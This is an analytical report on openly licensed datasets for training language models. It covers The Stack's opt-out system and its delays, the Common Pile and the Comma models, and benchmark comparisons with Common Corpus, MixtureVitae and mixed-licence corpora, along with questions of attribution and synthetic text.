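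Part of it may reflect how little Python was left. The 80 gigabytes of permissive Python left after near-deduplication would be about 27 billion tokens at three bytes each, so the model would have seen the same code roughly nine times. A larger model trained on more tokens might lose more. Kocetkov and colleagues say more research is needed to know whether the results hold for larger models and other languages.

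BigCode's later models don't settle this. StarCoder, a 15.5-billion-parameter model released in May 2023, matched or beat an early OpenAI coding model. The 15-billion-parameter StarCoder2 matched or beat a version of Meta's CodeLlama more than twice its size, but trailed the 33-billion-parameter DeepSeekCoder at completing code in popular languages. These models differ in how they were trained as well as in their data, and StarCoder2 was also trained on unlicensed code.

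### Who asked for removal

Repository owners can't use robots.txt to keep crawlers away, because GitHub controls that file for the whole site. BigCode gave them a way to request removal from The Stack instead. In November 2022 it released "Am I in The Stack", a web page where programmers enter a GitHub username to see which of their repositories the dataset contains. A link then opens a ready-made request on GitHub. Because owners send it from their own accounts, BigCode can check automatically that the request is genuine. It removes the code from the next release and keeps a record so that later versions leave it out.

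Few people asked to have their code removed at first. *SantaCoder* (2023), the paper on a small early model, reports 9 requests in the first round. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) gives the figure for StarCoder, and Lozhkov and colleagues give the figure for StarCoder2.

| Model | Objectors before training | Code covered |
|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (December 2022) | 9 | 299 repositories, of which 138 were in the dataset |
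| StarCoder (May 2023) | 44 | Not reported |
| StarCoder2 (February 2024) | 91 users and organisations | 1,561 repositories, 22,066 files |

Removal requests later rose, and by February 2026 programmers had opened 1,664 issues on BigCode's opt-out page, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / bigcode-project issue stats*. Some people may have opened more than one.

These small numbers do not show consent, because nobody knows how many of the millions of affected programmers had heard of the dataset. BigCode also consulted 50 people through interviews and workshops in early 2023. Most felt neutral or positive about models training on their permissively licensed code, and none of those interviewed wanted to opt out. But BigCode found them through an open-science community and events such as Open Data Day, where people are more likely than most to favour sharing.

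Some of the people who opted out wanted an opt-in system or thought it unfair to use their work without payment. Others worried about legal liability if a model's output led back to them, or had personal data in their code. A few thought their code was too poor to train on.

### How long removal took

BigCode planned to update the dataset every three months and at first moved faster. Version 1.1 came out on 1 December 2022, about a month after the first deadline for requests, and version 1.2 in March 2023, about six weeks after the second. The next release, version 1.3, removed repositories whose owners had opted out before 29 July 2026, according to BigCode's *Dataset Card for The Stack*. Someone who objected in mid-February 2023 thus waited more than three years for a release of the original dataset without their code. BigCode had said in 2022 that it planned to stop distributing the dataset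 in its existing form if it could not keep maintaining it.

Version 2 had delays too. In *Legal issue(s)* on Hugging Face, the user AverseABFun complained that a request made more than a year earlier had led to nothing. The records also differ on the removal deadline for StarCoder2. Lozhkov and colleagues give 20 November 2023, while the dataset's changelog gives 20 October. A programmer who objected between those dates cannot tell from these documents whether StarCoder2 was trained on their code.

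Removing code from the dataset does not remove what models have already learned from it. Hughes and colleagues describe removing specific information from a trained model as an unsolved technical problem. StarCoder2 was already public when BigCode updated version 2 of The Stack to exclude code from owners who had objected by 9 April 2024.

Removals are also hard to apply to existing copies of the dataset. People had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times by May 2023. The terms of use require them to switch to the newest version, but this depends on their compliance. Nvidia and JetBrains have trained models on earlier versions, and other corpora reuse the data, including the Common Pile in its *stackv2* subset.

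### Who has to act, and who gets credit

The main criticism is that the tool puts the work on owners, who have to learn that the dataset exists, check it for their code, file a public request and wait. One owner, valknight, found a project with no open licence in The Stack and, in *Legal issue(s)*, asked for distribution to stop until the project was removed. The reply pointed to the opt-out form.

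Hughes and colleagues defend opt-out as an addition to the licence filter. They argue that people who choose open-source licences often want others to reuse their code, and that the opt-out tool gives a choice to those who chose a licence before code models existed. This argument is fair for version 1 but fails for the unlicensed files in version 2, whose owners never signalled that they wanted their code reused. Of the 299 repositories in the first round of removal requests, version 1 had already excluded 161 because they had no permissive licence. Some of these were probably copyleft, but under version 2's rules the owners of any unlicensed ones would have had to object to keep them out.

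Opting out also does not remove copies of the code in other people's repositories. Open licences let anyone make such copies, and BigCode removes only the repositories belonging to the person who asks. Hughes and colleagues concede this and call for more work on consent mechanisms.

Many projects have several authors, but only the repository's owner can opt out. Hughes and colleagues say they chose this rule to mirror how GitHub works. In July 2026 a contributor to NixOS, a Linux distribution, used a forum thread called *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"* to ask somebody with authority over the project's account to submit a request. Others disagreed. One replied that the MIT licence already allows any use, and another wanted models to learn from NixOS code so that they would handle it better. Letting each contributor opt out would respect the first person's wishes but leave gaps in files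 that many people wrote.

The dispute over credit is harder to settle. A model that reproduces a function usually omits the copyright notice that MIT and similar licences require people to keep with the code. Hughes and colleagues write that BigCode therefore kept only licences without an attribution clause, but the published list includes MIT, Apache 2.0 and CC BY, which all have one. BigCode's terms also require users to respect attribution clauses.

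BigCode records where each file came from and offers search tools that let programmers check whether a model's output matches code in the dataset and find the source and licence. For StarCoder2, one tool finds exact copies of long passages and another finds looser matches. These tools help only if the user thinks to check, and an author whose code influenced an answer without appearing in it gets no credit.

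### The dataset since 2024

Hugging Face released *The Stack v3* in July 2026, covering public GitHub code as of August 2025. Before that, the dataset had gone years without an update, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an August 2026 newsletter article.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code collected up to | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Unlicensed files | Excluded | Included | Included |
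| Full size | 6.4 TB | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB |
| Code for training, in tokens | About 200 billion | About 775 billion | About 4.9 trillion |

The new version still includes unlicensed files, although the newsletter points out that the public has no right to reuse them. It marks every file as permissively licensed or unlicensed, so developers who want a stricter rule can filter out the unlicensed ones. They would still depend on automatic licence detection.

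Opt-outs remain available through the same tool. Hugging Face says that it applied existing requests before the release and will apply new ones before each update. It ran StarPII on the training version but not on the full corpus, which researchers need if they want to study the raw data. The full corpus may therefore republish email addresses and passwords from public repositories, including passwords that people originally published by mistake.

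## The Common Pile: training on openly licensed text

Software can often find a licence file in a code repository, but books, articles and web pages rarely come with one, so a developer who wants openly licensed prose has to establish the terms source by source. EleutherAI, the research group behind the Pile, spent two years doing this with the University of Toronto, Hugging Face and other partners, and released the Common Pile in June 2025. Kandpal and colleagues then trained the two Comma models on it to test whether openly licensed text is enough to make a capable model.

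### Whose licence counts

The Common Pile accepts licences that meet the Open Definition, but the team also required the copyright holder to have granted the licence. Three sources that look open did not meet this requirement.

Kandpal and colleagues rejected OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic papers, because its licence information is unreliable. They also rejected YouTube Commons, a collection of transcripts of videos that uploaders had marked CC BY. Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, reports in *Building Public Data for LLMs* that people have put this mark on clips of Breaking Bad and full episodes of the anime series Sailor Moon. Finally, they rejected a dataset of comments from the technology forum Hacker News. An account named after Y Combinator, which runs the forum, had posted the dataset on the data-sharing site Kaggle with MIT and CC0 labels. Y Combinator could not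 confirm that it had authorised the account, and the forum prohibits commercial use.

For YouTube, the team first chose channels that upload their own material, such as those of universities and government bodies, and then took only their CC BY videos. If a spot check found one unsuitable video, the team excluded the whole channel. This produced 1.1 million videos and 470,000 hours of speech, but only 4.7 billion tokens of transcripts.

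The team kept an open-access book only if its opening or closing pages contained a licence statement on the team's list. It dropped volunteer-run wikis that appeared to consist largely of song lyrics or transcripts, because their editors were unlikely to own the copyright. It accepted statements about the copyright status of other people's works only from the Library of Congress and HathiTrust, a digital library run by universities. Text by US federal employees is in the public domain by law.

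According to Biderman, the auditors first asked whether they could use a source. When they instead looked for a reason to disqualify it, less data passed but the results became much more reliable.

Requiring open licences excludes a lot of text, even where authors are used to sharing their work. The preprint repository arXiv holds more than 2.4 million papers, but the Common Pile includes the full text of only about 321,000, because most authors chose a stricter licence. It includes all the abstracts, which arXiv releases under CC0.

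The team left out text written by language models, because nobody has established whether the output of a model trained on unlicensed text can carry an open licence. For code, it kept only repositories from The Stack v2 in which every licence found was open, which excluded unlicensed files. The Open Definition allows copyleft code such as GPL projects, but BigCode had already removed it from The Stack v2, so the Common Pile lacks it too.

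### Searching the web for open licences

FineWeb and most other large corpora consist of web pages, so the web portion of the Common Pile matters most for closing the gap with them. Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots, about half of those available, for Creative Commons markers.

A licence marker may refer only to an image, so the team checked by hand the thousand largest domains that appeared to offer openly licensed text. They kept only the 537 whose licence covered all their text.

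These searches also miss pages. Many sites show their Creative Commons licence as an image badge, which text-processing tools often overlook. Some site owners write terms a machine cannot interpret, such as "MIT-ish terms" or "All rights reserved / CC-BY". Biderman describes combining human audits with AI tools and sending disagreements to another human. The human auditor was usually right. She adds that AI agents often can't read the sidebars and footers where sites put their licences.

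The raw web portion contains 51 million documents and 260 gigabytes of text. Removing non-English pages, noisy text and duplicates left 6.9 million documents and 58 gigabytes, or 15.2 billion tokens, which is about 3 per cent of the filtered corpus.

The hand check probably also affected what kind of web text was kept. A personal blog on its own small domain would not be among the thousand largest domains, and a blog on a big hosting platform would fail the check because other users of the platform reserve their rights. The audit may therefore have excluded some openly licensed hobby writing.

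### Eight terabytes, but far fewer useful tokens

Code makes up 4.8 of the Common Pile's 7.6 terabytes, and US patents make up another terabyte, so its total size is a poor measure of how much prose it contains. Kandpal and colleagues cleaned the corpus before training to produce the 1.8-terabyte Comma dataset. Most of what they removed was code. They kept only 15 programming and markup languages and, within those, only files that a classifier rated as educational or well documented, leaving 260 gigabytes of code.

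The Comma dataset has 464 billion tokens, so training a model on a trillion requires repeating some text. To decide what to repeat, the team tested each source that was large enough by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on that source alone for 28 billion tokens and measuring the result on standard benchmarks. The amount of text in a source was a poor guide to its quality. The team then set the weights by hand, using strong sources up to six times and only part of weak ones. An automatic method for choosing the weights did no better. The team assumed that sources too small to test were good and used them six times.

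Common Pile's *Comma v0.1 dataset* gives the token counts for the main stage of the 1-trillion-token run, from which the shares below follow.

| Source | Tokens available (billions) | Passes | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers (peS2o) | 43.3 | 6 | 25% |
| Stack Exchange | 23.9 | 6 | 14% |
| Code | 69.0 | 2 | 13% |
| Wikipedia and its sister sites | 15.8 | 6 | 9% |
| Creative Commons web pages | 15.2 | 6 | 9% |
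| GitHub discussions | 11.0 | 6 | 6% |
| US patents | 157.4 | 0.25 | 4% |
| All other sources | 128.0 | 0.25 to 6 | 19% |

Patents make up a third of the available tokens, but the training run used only a quarter of them. The sources it went through six times supplied 73 per cent of its training text but contain only about 126 billion tokens in total, an eighth the size of the run.

Training ended with a short "cool-down" on 15 sources, during which the model changed less and less at each step. Some small sources got two more passes here, making eight in all. For the 2-trillion-token model, the team doubled the passes over every source, so nine small sources, with about 4 billion tokens between them, got 16. The larger problem is that the model trained on the scientific papers, Stack Exchange, the Wikimedia sites and the web pages 12 or 13 times each.

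Developers who don't filter by each document's licence have much more text to choose from. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) reports a starting point of 25.25 trillion tokens from 152 open datasets for a recent run by Marin, an open model-building project. The datasets are open, but the documents in them may not all be openly licensed. Before cleaning, the Common Pile would come to about 1.9 trillion tokens at four bytes each, roughly a thirteenth as much.

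A larger starting pool helps even when the training run is short. In their announcement, Kandpal and colleagues say FineWeb has an advantage over their corpus because FineWeb's makers could discard more text and still have plenty left. They think unlicensed text has no special merit except that there is more of it. The small-model results only partly support this view.

### Seven corpora, one small model

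In their controlled test, Kandpal and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on the Common Pile and six other corpora. Three of the six are meant to contain only open text: KL3M, the Open License Corpus (OLC) and Common Corpus, which is multilingual. The other three, the Pile, OSCAR and FineWeb, are not limited to open text. OSCAR is web text with little filtering.

All seven tests are multiple choice. Besides HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, they include PIQA, where the model picks which of two ways of doing an everyday physical task would work, and three tests of science facts, common sense and social situations. The last column averages the seven tests. The paper reports slightly higher averages, probably because they still include Winogrande, the leaked test that the team says it left out.

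| Training data | ARC | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL3M | 31.8 | 26.3 | 29.9 | 58.2 | 34.2 |
| OLC | 33.1 | 27.5 | 33.8 | 59.4 | 35.3 |
| Common Corpus | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.6 | 61.0 | 35.7 |
| Comma dataset | 38.0 | 29.5 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 39.2 |
| The Pile | 37.0 | 27.8 | 35.8 | 66.8 | 38.0 |
| OSCAR | 35.4 | 27.6 | 40.8 | 69.7 | 39.4 |
| FineWeb | 38.0 | 29.1 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 42.4 |

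The Comma dataset beats the other open corpora by 3.5 to 5 points on average, which suggests that results from earlier open corpora underestimated how well open text can work for training. It trails FineWeb by 3.2 points on average, with the loss concentrated in a few tests, including HellaSwag (8.3 points) and PIQA (7.6 points).

Its advantage over FineWeb in academic knowledge is tiny. The two models have the same ARC score to one decimal place, and the margin on MMLU is 0.4 points, on a test where random guessing would score 25. A model this small has learned so little of what MMLU tests that the comparison is of little use for telling good corpora from bad ones.

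Two details of the set-up may have skewed the results in opposite directions. The team copied the settings of an earlier FineWeb experiment but raised the weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small, because this worked slightly better. It suspects this was due to repetition in its own dataset, in which case the change may have favoured that dataset. On the other hand, a good part of the Comma dataset is code, which none of the seven tests involves, so a version without code might have scored higher.

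The Common Pile includes question-and-answer datasets from the Data Provenance Initiative's audited collection, which could give it an unfair advantage on the tests, so Kandpal and colleagues also trained without them. The average score across the seven tests fell from 39.2 to 38.5, with the largest drop, 2.3 points, on HellaSwag. The corpus's advantage over other open corpora therefore doesn't depend on test-like material, although that material helps a little where the corpus is weakest. Other groups have since tested the dataset with their own training recipes.

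### The Comma models

The team trained even the Comma models' tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, on its own openly licensed data. The table compares the Comma models with some models of matching size and token count, and with Qwen3 8B. HumanEval and MBPP scores are pass@10 (ten attempts per problem).

| Test | Comma | Llama 1 | StableLM | Comma | Llama 2 | DeepSeek | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
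| Training tokens | 1 tn | 1 tn | 1 tn | 2 tn | 2 tn | 2 tn | 36 tn |
| ARC (harder set) | 52.8 | 44.5 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 48.5 | 49.5 | 57.2 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 34.8 | 45.2 | 49.8 | 45.8 | 48.5 | 77.0 |
| HumanEval | 36.5 | 19.9 | 23.1 | 44.2 | 26.1 | 43.1 | 94.5 |
| MBPP | 35.5 | 27.9 | 32.0 | 41.5 | 28.5 | 43.8 | 67.5 |
| HellaSwag | 62.6 | 76.2 | 75.6 | 64.4 | 76.2 | 74.1 | 77.0 |
| PIQA | 70.8 | 77.2 | 77.0 | 72.5 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 78.2 |
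| Average of all 11 tests | 54.7 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 57.4 | 55.8 | 58.8 | 71.3 |
| Average without code | 58.9 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 60.6 | 62.1 | 62.2 | 69.1 |

On the full average, the 1-trillion-token Comma model ranks first among the six models in its class, and the 2-trillion-token model beats Llama 2 but not DeepSeek. Kandpal and colleagues call this performance comparable to that of models trained on unlicensed text, which is a fair description of the scores.

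However, the lead depends on the two coding tests. Without them, the 1-trillion-token model drops from first place to fifth, about one point behind Llama 1, and the 2-trillion-token model drops below Llama 2. Programmers license their work openly more often than most writers do, so an openly licensed corpus has plenty of good code. A developer who only needs a coding model therefore loses less by using only openly licensed text than one who wants a general assistant. But the older models could also have been trained on more code, and the comparison doesn't measure how well they would then have done.

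The paper also says that the 1-trillion-token Comma model scores highest on more than half of the benchmarks. This holds against the three other models in its main chart, where Comma leads on six of 11. The appendix adds StableLM and OpenLLaMA, and StableLM's higher MMLU score reduces Comma's count to five.

Some of these wins are within the noise. The team ran two more 1-trillion-token trainings with small changes to the recipe, such as a larger batch size (the amount of text processed per step). On the harder ARC set, those runs scored 47.2 and 45.2, against 50.8 for a comparable version of the main run. Variation that large could easily have reversed Comma's two-point lead over StableLM on that test. It may also help explain the drop from 52.8 to 45.8 between the smaller and larger training budgets. HellaSwag scores, by contrast, stayed between 60.8 and 62.9 in all three runs, so the deficit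 of more than ten points against Llama 1 is a real weakness of the corpus.

Comparing the two Comma models gives a rough idea of how much repetition helps. The second model saw the same text about twice as often as the first, and its average score was 2.7 points higher, with gains of more than seven points on MMLU and HumanEval. The extra passes still improved the model, but the batch size and learning rate also changed, so the passes don't explain the whole gain. No run shows how much better the model would have been if trained on 2 trillion tokens of fresh open text.

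Qwen3 8B is far ahead on MMLU and code. Its 36 trillion training tokens are 78 times the whole Comma dataset, so matching that budget with this corpus would require an absurd amount of repetition. Kandpal and colleagues include it mainly for reference, but they also write that its scores confirm the benefit of a larger budget. Qwen3 also differs from Comma in its data and recipe, so the comparison can't show that any single factor caused the gap.

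HellaSwag is an exception even here. Qwen3 scores 77.0, while MPT, a 2023 model trained on about a thirty-sixth as many tokens, scores 77.6. Having fewer training tokens would not by itself explain Comma's weakness on this test, which suggests that the kind of text it was trained on is part of the reason.

### What open text leaves out

Kandpal and colleagues attribute the weak HellaSwag scores to a shortage of blogs, tutorials and hobby writing, and the mix of sources is consistent with that. The recipe site Foodista contributes 25 million tokens and the openly licensed news sites 64 million, while scientific papers and abstracts account for about a third of training. PIQA covers ordinary household tasks, so a shortage of how-to writing would lower scores there too.

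Modern books are also scarce in the collection, because few have open licences and US copyright had expired only on works published before 1929 when the team collected its data. Biderman worries that old books could teach a model the attitudes of the 1910s towards women, Muslims and people of colour, and that telegraphs are still common. She says almost no research exists on the question. The team gave old books little weight, and the three general book collections supplied about 2 per cent of the text in the main training stage.

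The corpus is also mostly English, by design, and its public-domain judgements follow US law. A book that is free to use in the United States may still be under copyright elsewhere, so a European developer would need to check local copyright before using the corpus.

Open data is even scarcer for the stage after pretraining. Comma can continue a text, but it was released without training in following instructions. When Willison (2025), in *Comma v0.1 1T and 2T*, gave the larger model the opening "Facts about pelicans:", it produced a list saying that pelicans are very good swimmers, divers, flyers, hunters, eaters, parents and friends. Turning it into a chat model would require example conversations, and Willison points out that most available sets derive from models trained on unlicensed data. A developer who used them would again be relying on the kind of data that the Common Pile excluded.

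### Errors that remain

Kandpal and colleagues expect that they missed some licence laundering. They collected the data in late 2024, and owners may have changed their licences since. Some public-domain documents also contain copyrighted text, for example when a US government publication quotes a copyrighted book.

The GitHub discussions have another problem, unrelated to licences, because the archive they come from doesn't record edits. The Common Pile therefore contains each comment as first posted, including any embarrassing sentence the writer later deleted or mistake they later corrected. The filters remove email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from these comments, but little other personal information.

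How many licensing errors are too many is an open question. Biderman gives the example of an audit that finds the wrong licence on seven of 1,000 papers. Should a developer use the other 993, and would the answer change if the audit found 70 errors? She says organisations currently decide case by case with their lawyers, and she wants a community standard. Weinberg (2025), in *do open datasets matter*, adds that the owner may matter as much as the number of errors, since ten bad tokens could be a bigger problem if Disney owns them.

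Weinberg has a more basic objection about attribution. A developer in the United States needs a licence only if training is not fair use. In that case the developer must also meet the licence's conditions, and most open licences require credit. It is unclear what crediting the writers of 2 trillion tokens would involve, especially in a model's answers.

This objection is strong against anyone who treats "openly licensed" as meaning "free of copyright problems", but weaker against the Common Pile itself. The team aimed to record each document's owner, licence and a link to the original, which makes it possible to credit the sources of the dataset. Creative Commons has suggested that a model could give enough credit by linking to the dataset. Crediting sources in individual answers is harder, and Kandpal and colleagues describe tracing a model's predictions back to the training text as an active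 area of research.

### Supply since the release

EleutherAI presented Common Pile v0.1 as a first step and promised bigger versions and more frequent releases. But by 30 May 2026, the dataset's Hugging Face page still listed only v0.1, with small data updates in August and November 2025. The project had not released a chat version of Comma either.

There is more text to collect. About half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, so the supply has been growing, though much of the recent text could be code. Many public-domain works exist only as audio or poor scans. The Library of Congress and Internet Archive contributed almost 300,000 books, many digitised with old text-recognition software, and better software could recover more usable text from them. The team's filters discarded nearly two thirds of the text from the Biodiversity Heritage Library, partly because of recognition errors.

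An open licence doesn't guarantee that text will stay easy to obtain. In July 2024 Stack Exchange stopped posting complete copies of its sites to the Internet Archive. Logged-in users can still download one site at a time, but the new files omit many questions, and sites that have closed are unavailable. Kandpal and colleagues had to combine copies uploaded by volunteers with the last official release. Stack Exchange supplied about a seventh of Comma's training data, all of it under CC BY-SA. The next version of the corpus will depend on whether volunteers keep copying the sites.

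## Same recipe, different datasets

The Common Pile's makers designed the small-model test that came with it, which ran for only 28 billion tokens. Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran a longer comparison of nine datasets in *open-sci-ref-0.02*. The team, which includes the dataset maker LAION and the Jülich supercomputing centre in Germany, trained models of 0.13, 0.4, 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters for 300 billion tokens on each dataset. They kept the tokenizer, model design, training settings and tests the same for every dataset at a given size.

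Nezhurina and colleagues describe three of the nine datasets as permissively licensed: Comma, the English part of Common Corpus, and MixtureVitae. They use the term loosely, because all three contain share-alike text such as Wikipedia. The other six have mixed or unspecified licences.

### Nine datasets, eleven tests

The average covers 11 tests: HellaSwag, MMLU, PIQA, the two ARC sets, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), LAMBADA (supplying the last word of a passage), COPA (picking a plausible cause or effect), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), OpenBookQA (science facts) and CommonSenseQA. These are the averages for the 1.7-billion-parameter models.

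| Dataset | Selected by licence | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | No | 64 |
| DCLM | No | 59 |
| FineWeb-Edu | No | 57 |
| MixtureVitae | Mostly | 56 |
| HPLT 2.0 | No | 56 |
| SlimPajama | No | 55 |
| The Pile | No | 54 |
| Comma dataset | Yes | 50 |
| Common Corpus (English) | Yes | 47 |

Comma and Common Corpus trail all six mixed-licence datasets at every model size. At 1.7 billion parameters, they stayed in the bottom two places, with Comma eighth and Common Corpus ninth, whichever single test the team left out.

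The table also shows that the capability lost to the licence rule depends on which unrestricted dataset Comma is compared with. Comma scores four points below the Pile, seven below FineWeb-Edu (the educational pages of FineWeb) and 14 below Nemotron-CC-HQ, a web corpus from the chip maker Nvidia that includes synthetic text (text that another model wrote or rephrased). All three comparisons use the same recipe, so the gap varies because of the choice of dataset.

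The team tuned its settings on FineWeb-Edu and an older web corpus called C4, then used the same settings for every dataset. Tuning for each dataset separately would have made it hard to distinguish the effect of data quality from the effect of tuning effort, but the shared settings may suit FineWeb-Edu slightly better than the others.

### Where the points go

| Test (% correct) | FineWeb-Edu | MixtureVitae | Comma | Common Corpus (English) |
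|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 67 | 55 | 53 | 45 |
| ARC (easier set) | 77 | 72 | 63 | 61 |
| ARC (harder set) | 48 | 41 | 36 | 32 |
| COPA | 82 | 72 | 71 | 71 |
| OpenBookQA | 42 | 36 | 33 | 31 |
| PIQA | 77 | 71 | 71 | 66 |
| BoolQ | 65 | 73 | 62 | 62 |
| WinoGrande | 62 | 59 | 60 | 56 |
| LAMBADA | 56 | 49 | 54 | 49 |
| MMLU | 26 | 39 | 27 | 25 |
| CommonSenseQA | 21 | 49 | 21 | 19 |
| Average of all 11 | 57 | 56 | 50 | 47 |
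| Average without MMLU and CommonSenseQA | 64 | 59 | 56 | 53 |

Comma's 14-point deficit on HellaSwag fits the shortage of blogs and how-to writing in openly licensed text. Its deficit on ARC is more surprising, because the Comma model narrowly came first on school science in the 28-billion-token test. FineWeb-Edu probably removes that advantage, since it selects web pages on the same subjects as Comma's papers and textbooks.

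The models trained on Comma and FineWeb-Edu score 27 and 26 on MMLU, where guessing would score 25, so their near-tie shows only that neither has learned to do the test. Both score 21 on CommonSenseQA, where guessing among five answers would score 20. Of the four datasets in the table, only MixtureVitae gives scores clearly above chance on these two tests.

Comma's WinoGrande score may be too high, because the corpus contains that test's data.

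The two comparisons also differ on the Pile, which Comma beat by about a point in the earlier one but trails by four here. This run is more than ten times longer, four of the 11 tests are new, and it doesn't use the stronger weight decay that suited the Comma dataset. Nobody has separated the effects of these changes.

### How Common Corpus was assembled

Pleias, a French AI company, built Common Corpus to be multilingual. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dataset has almost exactly 2 trillion tokens, 969 billion of them English.

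| Collection | Tokens (billions) | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Open Culture | 886 | Books and newspapers out of copyright |
| Open Government | 407 | Laws, court cases, patents, financial filings |
| Open Code | 283 | Code from The Stack |
| Open Science | 281 | Papers found through OpenAlex |
| Open Web | 73 | Wikipedia, Wikisource, Stack Exchange, YouTube transcripts |
| Open Semantic | 68 | Facts from Wikidata written out as sentences |

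About 57 per cent of the tokens in Common Corpus are in the public domain, which makes the permission to use them unusually secure, but much of the text is old. Less than 4 per cent of the tokens come from the web collection, and patents, which the Comma team used sparingly, account for roughly a fifth of the English tokens. The contents of Common Corpus alone could explain the low HellaSwag score of the model trained on it.

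Common Corpus also has weaker licence records than the Common Pile. It relies on OpenAlex and YouTube Commons, which Kandpal and colleagues rejected as unreliable when they built the Common Pile. They add that Common Corpus does not keep full licence information for every document. Langlais and colleagues say they provide a source link and licence for the vast majority of the corpus.

Pleias trained two small models on the corpus and calls them comparable to others of their size. On a grammar test covering many languages, the 1.2-billion-parameter model scored 79.7 per cent, against 79.9 for Google's Gemma 3 1B. On two tests of choosing the more plausible of two story endings or causes, it scored 52.6 and 54.1, against 59 for Gemma on both and 50 for guessing. The models learned grammar well but hardly any everyday reasoning, much as the English comparison suggests.

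### How MixtureVitae nearly catches up

Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) were more permissive about what they included in *MixtureVitae*. Its 211 billion tokens fall into three tiers. The safest contains text under explicit open licences, public-domain text, and synthetic text that meets the project's rules. Code from the first version of The Stack is in a separate tier because its licence filter can miss restricted files. The remaining tier is government material, including about 11 billion tokens from the websites of governments other than the US federal government. Copyright may protect the work of these other governments, so the team relies on fair use and the EU's text and data mining exception to include it.

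Two team members checked about 50 openly licensed websites by hand. The team also searched three existing web corpora for phrases such as "CC-BY-SA" and dropped pages that contained phrases like "all rights reserved". That search could still admit a page whose only Creative Commons notice applies to a photograph. MixtureVitae also uses YouTube Commons. Nguyen and colleagues call the dataset "permissive-first" and advise users to consult their own lawyers.

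The larger difference from Comma is that MixtureVitae includes a lot of instruction, reasoning and maths text in pretraining, much of it synthetic. Other developers usually add such material later.

To see what each part of the training data contributed, Nguyen and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, leaving one part out each time. Without the instruction and maths data, the score fell from 47 per cent to 3 on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and from 34 to 14 on MBPP, the Python test. Removing the web text instead lowered the scores by six points on GSM8K and one on MBPP.

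That material also accounts for most of the catch-up with FineWeb-Edu. MixtureVitae leads by 13 points on MMLU and 28 on CommonSenseQA, but trails on eight of the other nine tests. MMLU and CommonSenseQA usually require the model to choose the right answer from lettered options. A model that could answer the same question in another format can still fail if its training data rarely included this one, and MixtureVitae includes a large set of task examples that the team reformatted as multiple choice. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from familiarity with the format. Nezhurina and colleagues reach a similar view, and point out that Nemotron-CC-HQ, the other dataset with strong MMLU scores, also contains a lot of instruction-like text.

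Leaving out CommonSenseQA drops MixtureVitae from fourth place to seventh, while leaving out either COPA or HellaSwag raises it to third. The one-point gap between MixtureVitae and FineWeb-Edu is too small to be strong evidence that either dataset is better.

The MixtureVitae paper claims that its dataset surpasses FineWeb-Edu late in training, based on an average of 10 of the 11 tests that omits CommonSenseQA. On those 10 tests, MixtureVitae is about 3.5 points behind in the newer study. The newer study corrects for the length of the answer options on five tests, which may explain the reversal. Six of its ten authors also worked on MixtureVitae, and they deserve some credit for publishing the nine-test average, which weakens the case for their own dataset.

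### Why its rank rose with model size

MixtureVitae ranked eighth of the nine datasets at 0.13 billion parameters, seventh at 0.4 billion, fifth at 1.3 billion and fourth at 1.7 billion. The six mixed-licence datasets kept nearly the same order throughout.

Nezhurina and colleagues did not test the cause. A likely one is that the smallest models are too weak to learn much from worked reasoning or multiple-choice questions, so this material doesn't make up for MixtureVitae having less ordinary web text. Larger models can learn from it. This fits the shorter runs by Nguyen and colleagues, in which MixtureVitae's lead over other openly licensed datasets was clearest at 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters.

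A developer who tested only the smallest model size would have dismissed MixtureVitae. Assuming from the trend that it overtakes the other datasets at 70 billion parameters would be just as risky, because four sizes within a narrow range are weak evidence for that.

### Are the maths and code scores real?

After 300 billion tokens, the MixtureVitae model solved 53 per cent of GSM8K and 38 per cent of MBPP. SmolLM2, a Hugging Face model of the same size trained on 11 trillion tokens, solved 31 and 35 per cent. The model trained on Comma solved 6 and 22 per cent, and models trained on most of the mixed-licence web datasets solved 3 per cent or less of each. Nguyen and colleagues write that no other dataset produced meaningful coding ability, but this understates Comma's result on MBPP.

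Scores this far ahead of other models' could mean that test questions had leaked into the training data. The team searched all 346 million documents for runs of 13 words shared with the tests, after removing common words, and found the most overlap with the coding tests. They then deleted every overlapping problem from the tests and scored the models again. The GSM8K score rose from 53 to 54, and the MBPP score stayed at 38 even though a third of the MBPP problems had been removed.

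That is good evidence against copied questions. It is weaker evidence against close imitations, because a problem rewritten with new names and numbers shares few 13-word sequences with the original. The corpus includes the official practice questions for GSM8K, which is legitimate but means the model has trained on this kind of problem. The team reports no cleaned score for HumanEval, the test with the most overlap.

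### Can synthetic text be permissively licensed?

The Common Pile excludes text written by language models because the models may have trained on unlicensed text. MixtureVitae accepts such text if the model that wrote it has a permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0, and the material that prompted it is permissively licensed or in the public domain. Neither condition covers the text the model was trained on.

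Suppose a developer gives an Apache-licensed model an openly licensed encyclopaedia article about volcanoes and asks for ten exam questions with worked answers. The model learned to write exam questions from a web crawl that included thousands of copyrighted textbooks. MixtureVitae's rule would admit the questions, but the Common Pile's would not.

The copyright case for admitting them is fairly strong. Copyright protects particular expression, and a new question about volcanoes usually doesn't copy anyone's sentences. The model's developer and the article's owner have both allowed the use, so if training the model was lawful, it is hard to see who else would need to give permission. The exception is when a model reproduces a memorised passage, which its developer has no right to license. Putting an Apache label on that output would be licence laundering, though it might go undetected.

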